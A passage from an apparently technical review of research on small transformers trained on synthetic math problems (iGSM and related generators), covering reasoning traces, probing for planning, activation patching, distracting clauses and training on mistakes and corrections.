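Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that make little or no sense. For the swapped version, they paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace of an unrelated problem. For the shuffled versions, they shuffled together the tokens from the first 10% or more of a trace's sentences. They trained another model to give the answer without a trace. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

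| Training trace | op up to 15 | op = 15 | op = 20 | op = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The model with swapped traces scored 81.7%, but the model that went straight to the answer did better, which suggests that writing nonsense doesn't help. The average is high because the generator favors short problems. The swapped model solved almost every problem with up to four operations, but only about 30% of those with 11 operations and 20% of those with 15. A small network can evidently solve short problems internally, whatever it writes, but needs useful written steps for long ones.

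Light shuffling had almost no effect on the score. The model trained on lightly shuffled data scored 60.1% at op = 23, well within the noise of the standard model's 58.0%. None of its traces passed the check, because the model had learned to begin each one with an unreadable block. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled whole sentences, so the "10%" version scrambled about 21% of the tokens.

The model still seems to use the block to store numbers. In a printed example from the 30% version, the block contains the values 13 and 22 without any legible derivation. Both are correct, and the readable steps that follow use them. Light shuffling also affects only the first steps, which are usually the easiest because a solution has to start from given numbers. At 30%, accuracy clearly drops, but the model still solved three times as many problems at op = 15 as the model without traces.

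The effect of swapping appears to depend on the task. Puduppully and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of maze solving by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which models trained on swapped traces did well on unfamiliar types of maze, sometimes better than models trained on correct ones. They suggest the results differ because the unfamiliar mazes changed only the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas longer iGSM problems require more steps in sequence. Studying only mazes would have led to a quite different conclusion about whether the content of a trace matters.

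Puduppully and colleagues claim only that correct answers, valid traces and minimal traces don't always occur together, and that they occur together less often on problems longer than those in training. They reject the conclusion that traces don't matter, since standard traces clearly help on long problems. They also note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network. They did not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer, or how well a safety monitor that reads traces would perform.

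### Results from other generators

Two other groups trained networks of about the same size on different synthetic math, changing features that iGSM holds fixed. Neither group repeated the iGSM experiments exactly.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the same 12-layer network and arithmetic modulo 23. They replaced the stories with short formulas, such as a = 1 + 2 and s = 3 − a, and the model had to answer without writing any steps. When the formulas were listed in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem with up to five steps, the most it had seen in training. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% with seven.

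Lin and colleagues used activation patching to see how the model did so. They ran the model on two versions of a problem, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measured how much the output changed. The results indicated that the model computed each intermediate value as it reached the end of a formula and passed that value on to the next formula.

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the formulas in the training data, the model did not learn this method. Instead, it combined the numbers directly without working out what each variable stood for. This shortcut works for addition, where order doesn't matter, but fails when a variable comes after a minus sign, as in 3 − a. Lin and colleagues report the same weakness in the leading large language models of the time when they have to answer without writing out a trace. The order of the formulas therefore determined whether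 the small network reasoned step by step internally, which a researcher who tested only ordered formulas would have missed.

Lin and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict Part 2.1. iGSM also shuffles its sentences, but its models write out their calculations and only have to work out the dependencies internally. The result is harder to reconcile with Puduppully and colleagues' no-trace model, which solved 98% of shuffled problems at op = 5 and 94% at op = 7. Two differences may explain this. In iGSM, op includes given numbers and copied values, so a problem with the same op involves fewer real calculations. The iGSM model also saw new problems throughout training, whereas Lin and colleagues used each of their templates with only two sets of variable names. The failure on shuffled formulas might therefore shrink with more varied data.

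Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used GSM-Infinite, a related generator with ordinary instead of modular arithmetic. They trained models with 100 million weights and used a program to check every step of a solution as well as the answer. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, a model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20.

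On iGSM, both the original and the replicated model solved a substantial share of problems about one and a half times as long as any in training. On GSM-Infinite, accuracy fell close to zero on problems that exceeded the training length by a similar factor. The comparison is rough because the two generators count operations differently and the numbers in GSM-Infinite can grow large, but it suggests that how well a model handles problems longer than those in training depends heavily on the generator.

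Zhang and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. By this measure, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results on those with 15 to 20. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made the model succeed more consistently but did not make any more problems solvable.

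Zhang and colleagues also varied the story context, the setting and vocabulary used to turn a graph into text, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one context and added varying amounts of a second context, using only the simplest problems, with two operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of all lengths, split equally between the two contexts. When the second context had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to that context. With 1%, it succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations.

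So a network can master the dependencies in one setting and be unable to use that skill in another with the same underlying structure. The iGSM tests could not have revealed this, because their problems use the names seen in training. The exposure needed is also larger than "1%" suggests, since 1% of the 10-billion-token pretraining set is about 100 million tokens. This failure is probably less of a problem for models trained on natural text, at least in grade-school math, because they have already read about zoos, schools and shops in huge numbers of documents.

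## Testing natural-text models for planning

To test the planning claim on a natural-text model, researchers would have to adapt the probes used to support it. The meaning of a high score depends on how those probes work.

### How the original probes work

Ye and colleagues probed for six properties. The table shows how each one applies to the marsh problem when the model has written only its first step, that each manatee has 18 ilea.

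| Property | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Does the final answer depend on the walruses per estuary? | No |
| Dependent | Do the organs per manatee depend on the ilea per manatee? | Yes |
| Known | Has the trace computed the manatees per salt marsh? | No |
| Value | What is the number of ilea per manatee? | 18 |
| Can come next | Are all the inputs for the walruses per estuary available? | Yes |
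| Necessary and can come next | Are the walruses per estuary both needed and computable now? | No |

The dependence probe reads the network at the end of the problem statements, and the necessity probe reads it at the end of the question. The other four probes read it before the first solution sentence and after each later one.

An ordinary linear probe applies a linear classifier to the model's internal state at some token. The classifier decides from a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. This works when the same question applies to every text, but here each question concerns a particular quantity, and there are about 100,000 possible names. Ye and colleagues therefore developed V-probing (V for "variable"). They cut the text at the chosen point, append the quantity's name between two special markers, and apply the classifier to the last layer's state at the closing marker.

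They keep the pretrained network's weights fixed and train only the classifier and a small adjustment to the input embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The adjustment has rank 8, so it can shift those lists along only eight directions. The embedding needs some adjustment because the pretraining data did not include the markers.

The trainable parts might still learn to solve the task themselves. To check this, Ye and colleagues repeated the procedure on a transformer with random weights. If the random network scores much lower, most of the performance must come from the pretrained weights. They report that the pretrained network clearly beat both the random network and a baseline that always guesses the more common label, except on some of the longest problems.

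This baseline is important because the probes had a lot of training data. In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues calculate that one probe saw half as many tokens as the medium-level network did in pretraining, and a quarter as many at the hard level. They call this "a lot" and add a second version trained on far fewer examples but with more trainable weights.

Even with the random baseline, the network can work out whether a quantity is necessary after it receives the quantity's name, because all 12 pretrained layers process the name before the classifier reads the network's state. A high score shows that the network can do this for any quantity someone names, before it writes any steps. That is a substantial ability, but it's weaker than having already listed every quantity it will need.

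### Necessary parameters before the first step

The table shows the percentage of quantities that the probe correctly labeled as necessary or unnecessary in medium-level problems. For re-asked problems, op refers to the original question.

| Position of the question | Problems | op = 15 | op = 20 | op = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Ordinary | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.7 |
| Last | Re-asked | 93.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
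| First | Ordinary | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| First | Re-asked | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.2 |

When the question comes last, re-asking raises the error rate at op = 15 from 0.2% to 6.6%. The probe is still right about most quantities, so the network can't simply be treating everything on the original chain as necessary. Accuracy falls less when the question comes first, perhaps because the network can then sort the quantities as it processes them.

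Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the "full list" of necessary parameters before it starts. Their percentages measure accuracy on single quantities, but a list is correct only if every entry is. If errors were independent, the list for a problem with 20 quantities would be fully correct 96% of the time at 99.8% accuracy, but only about 26% of the time at 93.4%. At op = 23, the 94.7% accuracy on ordinary problems would give about 34%, yet the original model solved 77% of those problems. Errors probably cluster in certain problems, so the true share of correct lists should be higher. But the figures suggest the model often solves a problem without a complete and correct list at the start, perhaps by working out some later steps as it writes.

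The best evidence that the probe reads something relevant to the model's behavior is that, before the first step, it usually labeled unneeded quantities as necessary if the model went on to compute them. In correct solutions to re-asked problems at op = 15, the model computed 332 unneeded quantities. The probe had correctly labeled only 105 of these (31.6%) as unnecessary, whereas it labeled 93.4% of all quantities correctly.

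However, this is only a correlation, and the probe might have learned the same shortcut as the model. Ye and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary problems, in which the question always concerns the end of the main chain. A probe that relies on this pattern would mislabel the rest of the original chain in a re-asked problem, and most of the model's unneeded steps also fall there. Training the probe on re-asked problems and repeating the comparison would help separate the two explanations.

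### All-pair dependency and Davis's objection

Ye and colleagues found the result for dependence especially surprising. The probe tests whether the model has worked out, before reading the final question, if one quantity depends on another, directly or through intermediate quantities. With the question last, accuracy was above 99% at every medium-level length for both dependent and independent pairs, even when the first quantity later turned out to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues call this skill all-pair dependency. They argue that the model didn't need it to fit the training data, because the training solutions compute only necessary quantities. They suggest that this may be the first evidence of a language model learning a skill it didn't need, and perhaps an early sign of general intelligence.

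Davis objects that the network was trained to predict the next token, which isn't the same as solving the problem. He argues that knowing the dependencies would probably help with that prediction, so the skill isn't surplus.

He doesn't explain how it would help, but the generator suggests one way, if the network was learning to predict the problem text as well as the solutions. That seems likely because Ye and colleagues joined the two into continuous training text. Dependencies in iGSM never form a loop. In the marsh problem, the manatees per salt marsh depend on the ilea per manatee, so the rule for ilea per manatee can't mention the manatees per salt marsh. A network predicting the names in a rule can therefore exclude every quantity that depends, directly or through intermediate steps, on the one being defined.

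When the question comes last, the network has only a few tokens between reading it and writing its first step, which also favors working out dependencies in advance. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed at about 98% or more when the question came first and the network could have ignored the irrelevant quantities.

Davis seems right that the skill helps to fit the training data. His comparison with word embeddings is less convincing, because embeddings record general associations between words, while a dependency in iGSM holds for only one problem and the network has to work it out from sentences it has just read. His objection does not undermine the finding that a small transformer can do this, although V-probing again does not show whether the network does so before the probe names the two quantities.

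The objection also makes transfer to natural text less likely. The first incentive comes from definitions that appear in random order but never form a loop. A story about a shopping trip mostly introduces quantities in the order a reader needs them, so a model trained on such stories benefits less from tracking every pair.

### How to repeat the test on an open model

The main difficulty is getting labels. The iGSM generator supplies them automatically, but testing an open model on iGSM problems shows only how it handles iGSM's peculiar text. People could label ordinary word problems by hand, although a problem like Betty's has more than one valid graph. A compromise is to generate the graph first, have another model turn it into a story, and check that the story preserves every dependency and distractor.

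Probe labels can come from the graph or from the model's own trace. The two may differ for natural-text models, which learn from solutions of many styles and so may compute quantities that the answer doesn't require. The planning claim requires both tests, because a probe for necessary parameters tests whether the network has computed which parameters the answer requires, and a probe for the quantities that will appear in its trace tests whether its early state predicts what it writes.

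A random network is too weak as the only baseline here, because a probe on a pretrained model could beat it through word associations alone, such as the one between revenue and prices. Scrambling the rules in the problem while keeping the names and the question would test for this. If the probe's predictions barely change, it was relying on word associations.

Re-asked problems are an even better control. The number of organs per manatee is necessary for the original marsh question but not for one about salivary glands per manatee. If a researcher tests only quantities whose label changes between two questions about the same text, a probe that ignores the question will get exactly half of the labels right. The two questions should also have similar wording, or the probe could use word overlap again.

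When one label is much more common than the other, a probe can have high overall accuracy and still miss most cases of the rarer label. Ye and colleagues note that 92% of the labels are negative for the last property in the table above, whether a quantity is both necessary and ready to be computed. A probe that always answered "no" would therefore be 92% accurate. Suppose that a probe for this property is 95% accurate on 1,000 cases, of which 920 are negative and 80 are positive. It makes 50 mistakes, and if all of them are missed positives, it finds only 30 of the 80 positives, or 37.5%.

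Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by also reporting results for positives and negatives separately. At op = 23, with the question last, their probe for this property correctly classified 93.4% of the positives and 99.1% of the negatives. A replication on an open model should also report the two separately.

To test whether the network uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the trace changes. The re-asked marsh problem would work well for this. They could run the model on both questions, copy the states at the end of one question into the other run, and let the model continue. If those states contain a plan, the model should switch to the other question's quantities and keep using them for several steps. If only the first step changes, the model is more likely choosing each step as it goes. A null result would be harder to interpret because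 the model can still attend to the original question.

### Probing studies on natural-text models

Nobody appears to have published a probe for necessary parameters in a natural-text model. Existing studies test related properties, some of them fairly similar.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's state at the end of a prompt predicts features of the response it is about to write. They used base and fine-tuned versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. For math, they gave the models problems from GSM8K and MATH, a harder benchmark, and counted the steps in each model's own solution. They then trained small neural networks as probes to predict that count from the model's state before it wrote anything.

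The probe's predictions correlated strongly with the actual counts for the fine-tuned models and less strongly for the base models. The correlation remained positive when Dong and colleagues trained the probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other. Probes also predicted which animal a model would introduce into a story and which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning.

A model could represent how many steps a problem takes without having identified any of the necessary parameters. The number of steps may also follow from features of the problem, such as the amount of text or how many numbers it contains, and a probe could rely on these without detecting a plan. Comparing the probe with a simple prediction from the problem's length would show how much the probe adds. Dong and colleagues didn't intervene on the internal states, and they call the causal role of these representations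 a primary challenge for future work.

V-probing has already been applied to natural-text models, though for a different purpose. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used V-probing on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and on several versions of that model with further training. They used the probes to look for the correct answer in the last layer's state before the model had written anything. The tasks include logic puzzles and problems from MATH, which they turned into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions.

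| Task | Guessing | Random network | Qwen2.5-7B base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, true or false | 50.0 | 53.7 | 64.9 |
| Hard multi-step deduction, true or false | 50.0 | 51.7 | 92.4 |
| Medium multi-step deduction, multiple choice | 25.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 |

The pretrained model scored higher than the random one on every task, so its weights contribute something. But in the third row, the random network got more than twice as many answers right as guessing would, although Zhang and colleagues write that probing a random network does no better than guessing. Without the random baseline, the full gap between 25% and 100% would look like evidence of reasoning in the pretrained model.

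The same study's results are a good reason not to equate readable information with a plan. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to respond correctly when its early signal for the right answer was stronger. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen correct response had a stronger signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no relationship. On the true-or-false MATH questions, the score was only 0.59 before the model wrote its trace and rose to 0.70 afterwards. On the two sets of hard logic puzzles, it rose from about 0.56 to about 0.85.

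In that model, the early state was only weakly related to the final answer. This doesn't contradict the planning claim, because a solver can identify which quantities to compute before computing the result. The iGSM model without traces also couldn't answer most long problems. Researchers should check a probe for necessary parameters the same way, by comparing its early predictions with the steps the model later writes.

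### Interventions on natural-text models

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, come closest to testing a plan for math problems. They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open 80-layer model, on variants of GSM8K problems. They argue that the model strips away the story's details by layer 22, selects the required operations by layer 36, fills in the numbers by layer 40 and then computes the result.

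They used probes to identify three of these stages. For example, the accuracy of a probe for names from the story fell from 78% to 53%, close to chance, at layer 22. They had no probe for the choice of operations because the model might use any of many equivalent formulas to solve a problem, which makes the choice hard to label, as in Betty's problem.

For that stage, they used activation patching on pairs of problems. One problem in each pair needs an extra operation, and they padded the other with irrelevant text to the same length. They ran the model on the problem with the extra operation, replaced its internal states throughout the problem text with those from the padded problem, and then let it write its solution. An effect of 1 means the correct answer to the problem with the extra operation became as unlikely as it is when the model is given the padded problem. The effect was close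 to 1 below layer 22 but had dropped to 0.21 by layer 36. The model apparently reads the required operations from the problem text between those layers.

In a second experiment, Qu and Gomes gave the model the longer problem together with a written solution that lacked the extra step. They replaced only the state at the solution's last token with the corresponding state from the shorter problem. At layer 30 this had almost no effect (0.08), but at layer 36 it made the model much more likely to announce its answer (0.88). So by layer 36 the state contains information about whether the written steps are enough, and the model uses it.

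This is causal evidence from a large natural-text model, but "before" has a different meaning here. Part 2.1 claims that the model identifies the necessary quantities before it writes the first step. Qu and Gomes show that operations come before numbers in the order of the layers. Models run through the layers again for every token, so one that chose each step only when it reached that step could produce the same pattern. Qu and Gomes's second experiment takes place after the solution has been written out. They also test which operations a problem needs, which is similar to testing which quantities it needs, but not the same.

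Their work on distractors is more directly relevant. They added an irrelevant clause to each problem and compared it with a neutral clause containing the same number. When the model failed with the irrelevant clause but succeeded with the neutral one, they copied the states for the problem text from the successful run into the failed one. Copying had its full effect up to layer 22, but an effect of only 0.10 at layer 36. The irrelevant clause therefore seems to cause errors in the layers that choose the operations.

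They then identified 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that respond to the irrelevant clause. Attention heads move information between tokens. Switching off all 297 reduced accuracy on problems the model normally solves from 100% to 2%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 98%. Two people who didn't know which heads were off classified a sample of the resulting failures. In 91% of them, both judged that the model had read the problem correctly but chosen wrong operations or left some out.

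The random heads all came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison shows that these layers matter, but removing 297 other heads from the same layers might do similar damage. Qu and Gomes also doubled the output of the 134 heads that push against using the irrelevant clause, which corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling heads that push toward using the clause corrected 33%, and doubling random heads corrected 19%. Doubling the first group helped most, but a good part of the improvement isn't specific to that group.

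*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if its internal state encodes a later token in advance and this encoding influences the tokens leading up to it. On short programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, planned in some cases and improvised in others, with no clear pattern. It also improvised on a poetry task where an earlier study had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned. Some of Gemma's plans led to wrong answers. The base model could also plan, so fine-tuning it to follow instructions didn't create the ability.

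*Where's the Plan?* (2026) illustrates why probes aren't enough. It covers open models, including Qwen3 with up to 32 billion weights and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion. Their states at a line break contained information consistent with a plan for what comes next. But interventions indicated that these models continued to rely on the last word's token, not on the state at the line break. A researcher who used only probes would probably have placed the plan there.

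Both studies test whether a model encodes particular later words, which is a much simpler kind of plan than a set of necessary quantities. But they show that a natural-text model can look ahead on one task and not on another, so a single positive result for necessary quantities would be weak evidence about models in general.

### How large models handle irrelevant quantities

Testing a model's behavior takes less work than examining its internals, and it doesn't require access to the weights. It can't show that a model plans early, but a model that often computes irrelevant quantities, or uses them in its answer, probably doesn't.

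The spring 2024 results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on simplified iGSM problems are now mostly of historical interest. Ye and colleagues describe GPT-4o as almost randomly guessing from op = 11, and GPT-4 Turbo from op = 9. This seems a little too harsh on GPT-4o, which did better than always answering zero at all ten lengths from 11 to 20, a result that would be very unlikely by chance.

A bigger limitation is that Ye and colleagues checked only the final answers and reported no rate for unneeded quantities. We therefore can't compare how often GPT-4o and the small models computed something irrelevant, and the planning claim depends on that comparison.

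Large models initially seemed to do poorly in tests with ordinary word problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made of new versions of GSM8K problems. In one test, they added a clause that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They concluded that the models match patterns and don't reason.

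A re-run in March 2026 suggests that much of the drop came from ambiguous clauses. It tested GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style. Accuracy on all 945 usable problems dropped as it had originally. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. On these, accuracy was at most two percentage points below normal, a difference that could easily be chance.

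The rejected clauses show why. One says the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which a reader might take as information about their weight now. But an approved clause says four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which clearly doesn't change the number of children.

The filtering may also have made the test too easy. A clause that one language model classifies as irrelevant probably won't distract other language models, so this selection favors a small drop. Filtering with a second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models' classifications often differed, but the drop was again indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 problems in the stricter set, the test could miss a real effect of a few points. People would have to judge the clauses to settle whether any difficulty remains.

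Even a perfect score on such problems would be weak evidence for the planning claim. A remark about siblings stands out from the rest of a story about counting children, so a model can ignore it without tracing any dependencies. In iGSM, the sentence about the walruses has the same form as the necessary sentences, so only the dependency graph shows it is irrelevant. A closer behavioral test would give current models ordinary stories whose distractors are as plausible as the necessary quantities, then change the question so that some of the distractors become necessary.

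Ambiguity may also affect the internal evidence. Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose irrelevant clauses and chose ones plausible enough to distract. They checked a sample by hand to confirm that the clauses didn't change the correct answer. But if some clauses were as ambiguous as those in the re-run, part of what they describe as a corrupted plan could be a sensible plan for a different reading of the problem.

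## Testing for error detection and error correction

Ye and colleagues also applied their probes to incorrect solutions. From the results, they claimed that a model's internal state often reveals its mistakes, and later that a model learns to correct mistakes only if its pretraining data includes corrections. Studies of natural-text models support the first claim fairly well. The second is much harder to test, mainly because natural text already contains corrections.

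### The first wrong step

In the marsh problem, the synthetic models' usual mistake would be to start computing the organs per manatee before the salivary glands. Ye and colleagues took the first wrong quantity in each failed solution and checked what two of their probes predicted about it. One probe predicts whether a quantity can come next, and the other predicts whether it is also necessary. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for medium-level problems in which the question comes last.

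| Probe | Quantities | op = 20 | op = 21 | op = 22 | op = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can come next | All | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Can come next | First wrong one | 75.8 | 75.6 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Necessary and can come next | All | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Necessary and can come next | First wrong one | 52.2 | 47.6 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

The correct prediction for the wrong quantities is always "no", but the second probe predicted "yes" for about half of them. In those cases, the model's internal state resembled its state before a valid step. Ye and colleagues conclude that many mistakes are systematic and come from errors in the model's "mental process" rather than from randomness in choosing the next token.

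The link is probably real, but the drop from 99% to about 50% makes it look stronger than it is. The 99% figure covers every quantity in the problem, including many that the model would never be close to writing. The first wrong quantities are among the hardest cases, because the model itself failed on them. A probe that reads the same state would do badly on them even if misjudging readiness did not cause the mistake.

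The two probes also contradict each other. At op = 23, 667 of the 669 wrong quantities lacked an input, so "no" was the correct prediction for both probes. The first probe predicted "no" for 473 quantities and the second for only 284. For at least 189 quantities, the first probe indicated that an input was missing while the second indicated that the quantity was ready and needed. It's therefore risky to describe a probe's output as what the model "thought", as Ye and colleagues do.

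Davis denies that any of this explains why mistakes occur. He considers "systematic" only a vague description of them. Ye and colleagues also found that probes can detect some mistakes before the model writes its first step, but Davis thinks this gives only a little information about when the error arises. He seems right, because to explain the mistakes, researchers would have to identify what makes the network misjudge one quantity and not another, and show that changing it prevents the mistake. The probe results do narrow the possible causes, since they suggest that for many mistakes the problem exists before the model picks a token.

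### Retrying when the probe detects a mistake

In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues report that when a model makes its first mistake, the first probe has about a 60% chance of correctly indicating that the quantity can't be computed yet. This matches the hard-level results in Part 2.1, which range from 57% to 64%. Part 2.1 treats the cases that the probe gets wrong as evidence of faulty planning, while Part 2.2 treats the cases that it gets right as evidence that the model is "regretful". Both interpretations could be correct, but for different mistakes.

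The probe detects 60% of mistakes and wrongly indicates a missing input for only about 1% of the quantities that are ready, so a warning is far more common at a mistake than at a valid step. Ye and colleagues suggest that the signal appears once the model has named a quantity because its attention can then focus on that quantity's inputs, whereas before that it has to process every candidate at once.

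They then used the probe to guide the model, in a procedure they call "retry upon regret". After each sentence of the solution, the probe checks whether the quantity was ready. If it wasn't, the program deletes the sentence and has the model write another, choosing tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities. The program allows up to 10 retries per solution.

On medium-level problems with op = 23, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. It still did better than beam search, a standard method that develops several candidate solutions in parallel and keeps the most probable. Beam search barely improved accuracy even with 32 candidates. The gain was much larger when Ye and colleagues replaced the probe with a perfect detector.

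The paper describes this as the difference between 99% and 100% accurate detection, which is misleading because the probe detects only 60–75% of actual mistakes. Suppose a solution has 15 steps and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the valid ones. At op = 23, about 16 in 100 solutions contain a quantity computed too early. The probe would catch about 11 of these mistakes and would also flag about 15 valid steps in those 100 solutions. The false alarms do little harm, but each retry gives the model another chance to write a wrong quantity that the probe misses. This may be why the gain was only two points even though the probe could catch most of the mistakes.

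### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

To produce retry data, the generator inserts a wrong quantity before each step with a fixed probability, called the error rate. It then adds a special token that withdraws the quantity, and can insert another wrong one in the same place with the same probability. In the marsh problem, a solution might start to define the organs per manatee, withdraw this, and define the manatees per salt marsh instead. The token always comes right after the wrong quantity's name, so the model never has to recover from a wrong number that later steps have already used.

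Solutions with mistakes are longer, so models trained at higher error rates saw fewer problems in the same number of training tokens. The table shows the percentage of fully correct solutions on the longest test problems.

| Error rate | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
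| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The small gains at a rate of 0.05 could be due to chance, given how much two runs of the same recipe differed in the replication by Puduppully and colleagues. The gains at 0.5 are much less likely to be due to chance, because they appear in all four settings and range from about 8 to 16 points.

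Ye and colleagues found that training a model on many mistakes rarely leads it to make more of them. At an error rate of 0.2, the model withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, even on long problems, because a correct step is still the most likely continuation in the training data. This is true even at a rate of 0.5. If there are two valid next quantities and eight invalid ones, each valid quantity has a probability of 25% and each invalid one about 6%. However, at this rate the models withdrew two to four steps per problem. Ye and colleagues could reduce this by masking the mistakes, so that the model still read the wrong quantities but did not train on predicting them. Masking made little difference to accuracy, and the solutions stayed minimal apart from the withdrawn steps.

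Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new skill, error correction. However, retry data also directly teaches the model which quantities can't be computed yet, information that error-free solutions don't state. The model could therefore improve by making fewer mistakes. The low number of retries doesn't rule out error correction, since a gain of 14 points requires only 0.14 successful corrections per problem. A simple test would be to block the withdrawal token when the model solves test problems. If accuracy stayed high, most of the gain would have come from preventing errors rather than correcting them.

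Another experiment by Ye and colleagues fits the prevention reading. Real mistakes are hard to produce automatically for ordinary math solutions, so they tried a substitute that needs no understanding of the problem. They took a quantity from later in the same solution, inserted it too early, and then withdrew it. Some of these insertions aren't mistakes, because the later quantity may already be computable. Even so, training with an error rate of 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 95.5% across all the tests, compared with 91.8% for error-free training. They attribute the improvement to the data encouraging the model not to skip steps.

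The substitute stops working at high rates. At a rate of 0.5, average accuracy fell to 74.6%, compared with 97.5% for genuine mistakes at the same rate. Presumably the model learned to withdraw valid steps. This matters for applying the method to natural text, where nobody can guarantee that every inserted mistake is wrong and every correction is right. Ye and colleagues' claim, "The more mistakes the better", probably holds only for perfectly labeled mistakes.

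### The failure of light fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues next tested whether a model pretrained on error-free solutions could learn to correct errors later. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the existing weights. They tried add-ons from rank 4, the most restricted, to rank 256, with and without masking, and trained for about as many steps as in pretraining. The table shows average accuracy across all tests for retry data with an error rate of 0.2.

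| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8 |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA at rank 4 | 85.2 |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA at rank 128 with masking (the best LoRA result) | 92.9 |
| Error-free pretraining, then fine-tuning of all weights | 96.9 |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2 |

LoRA with a low rank made the model worse, and the best LoRA result improved accuracy by about one point. Ye and colleagues contrast this with error detection, which a probe can learn with almost no training. They suggest that correction is harder because the model has to revise its internal computation to find an alternative step.

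The fourth row is a problem for their conclusion. A model that had seen only error-free solutions in pretraining did learn from retry data once all its weights could change. Only training a small add-on failed, so the experiment doesn't show that corrections have to come early. Ye and colleagues reply that fine-tuning all the weights took as many tokens as pretraining and is essentially continued pretraining. They have a fair point about the amount of training required, but if any sufficiently large amount of later training counts as pretraining, the claim that correction must be learned in pretraining becomes partly true by definition.

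Ye and colleagues also report that this late training did no better than pretraining on retry data for the same total number of tokens. This gives developers who plan to use corrections a reason to include them from the start. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't work on a model with a different training history.

### Detecting errors in natural-text models

The closest published tests of detection concern calculation mistakes, which iGSM nearly rules out. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied wrong sums in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model three-digit additions and read its internal state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Their probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be correct, on a data set where guessing would give 50%.

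Other probes could recover the correct first digit from the same state even when the model then wrote a wrong one. A probe might do this by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this explanation because the numbers are already readable at layer 5, while the correct result becomes readable only in much later layers. They conclude only that the state contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the model does not fully use.

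Probes trained on bare sums also detected wrong steps in word problems, with about 85% accuracy. These were addition-only problems from GSM8K, which the model solved by writing each step as an equation. Probes that had learned only quirks of the bare sums would not have done this well. But the fixed equation format makes these solutions more like iGSM's than like ordinary prose.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe for correction. It flagged 200 steps, 178 of which were wrong. They told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. With the best wording, this corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. As on iGSM, a good detector led to only a small improvement in the model's work.

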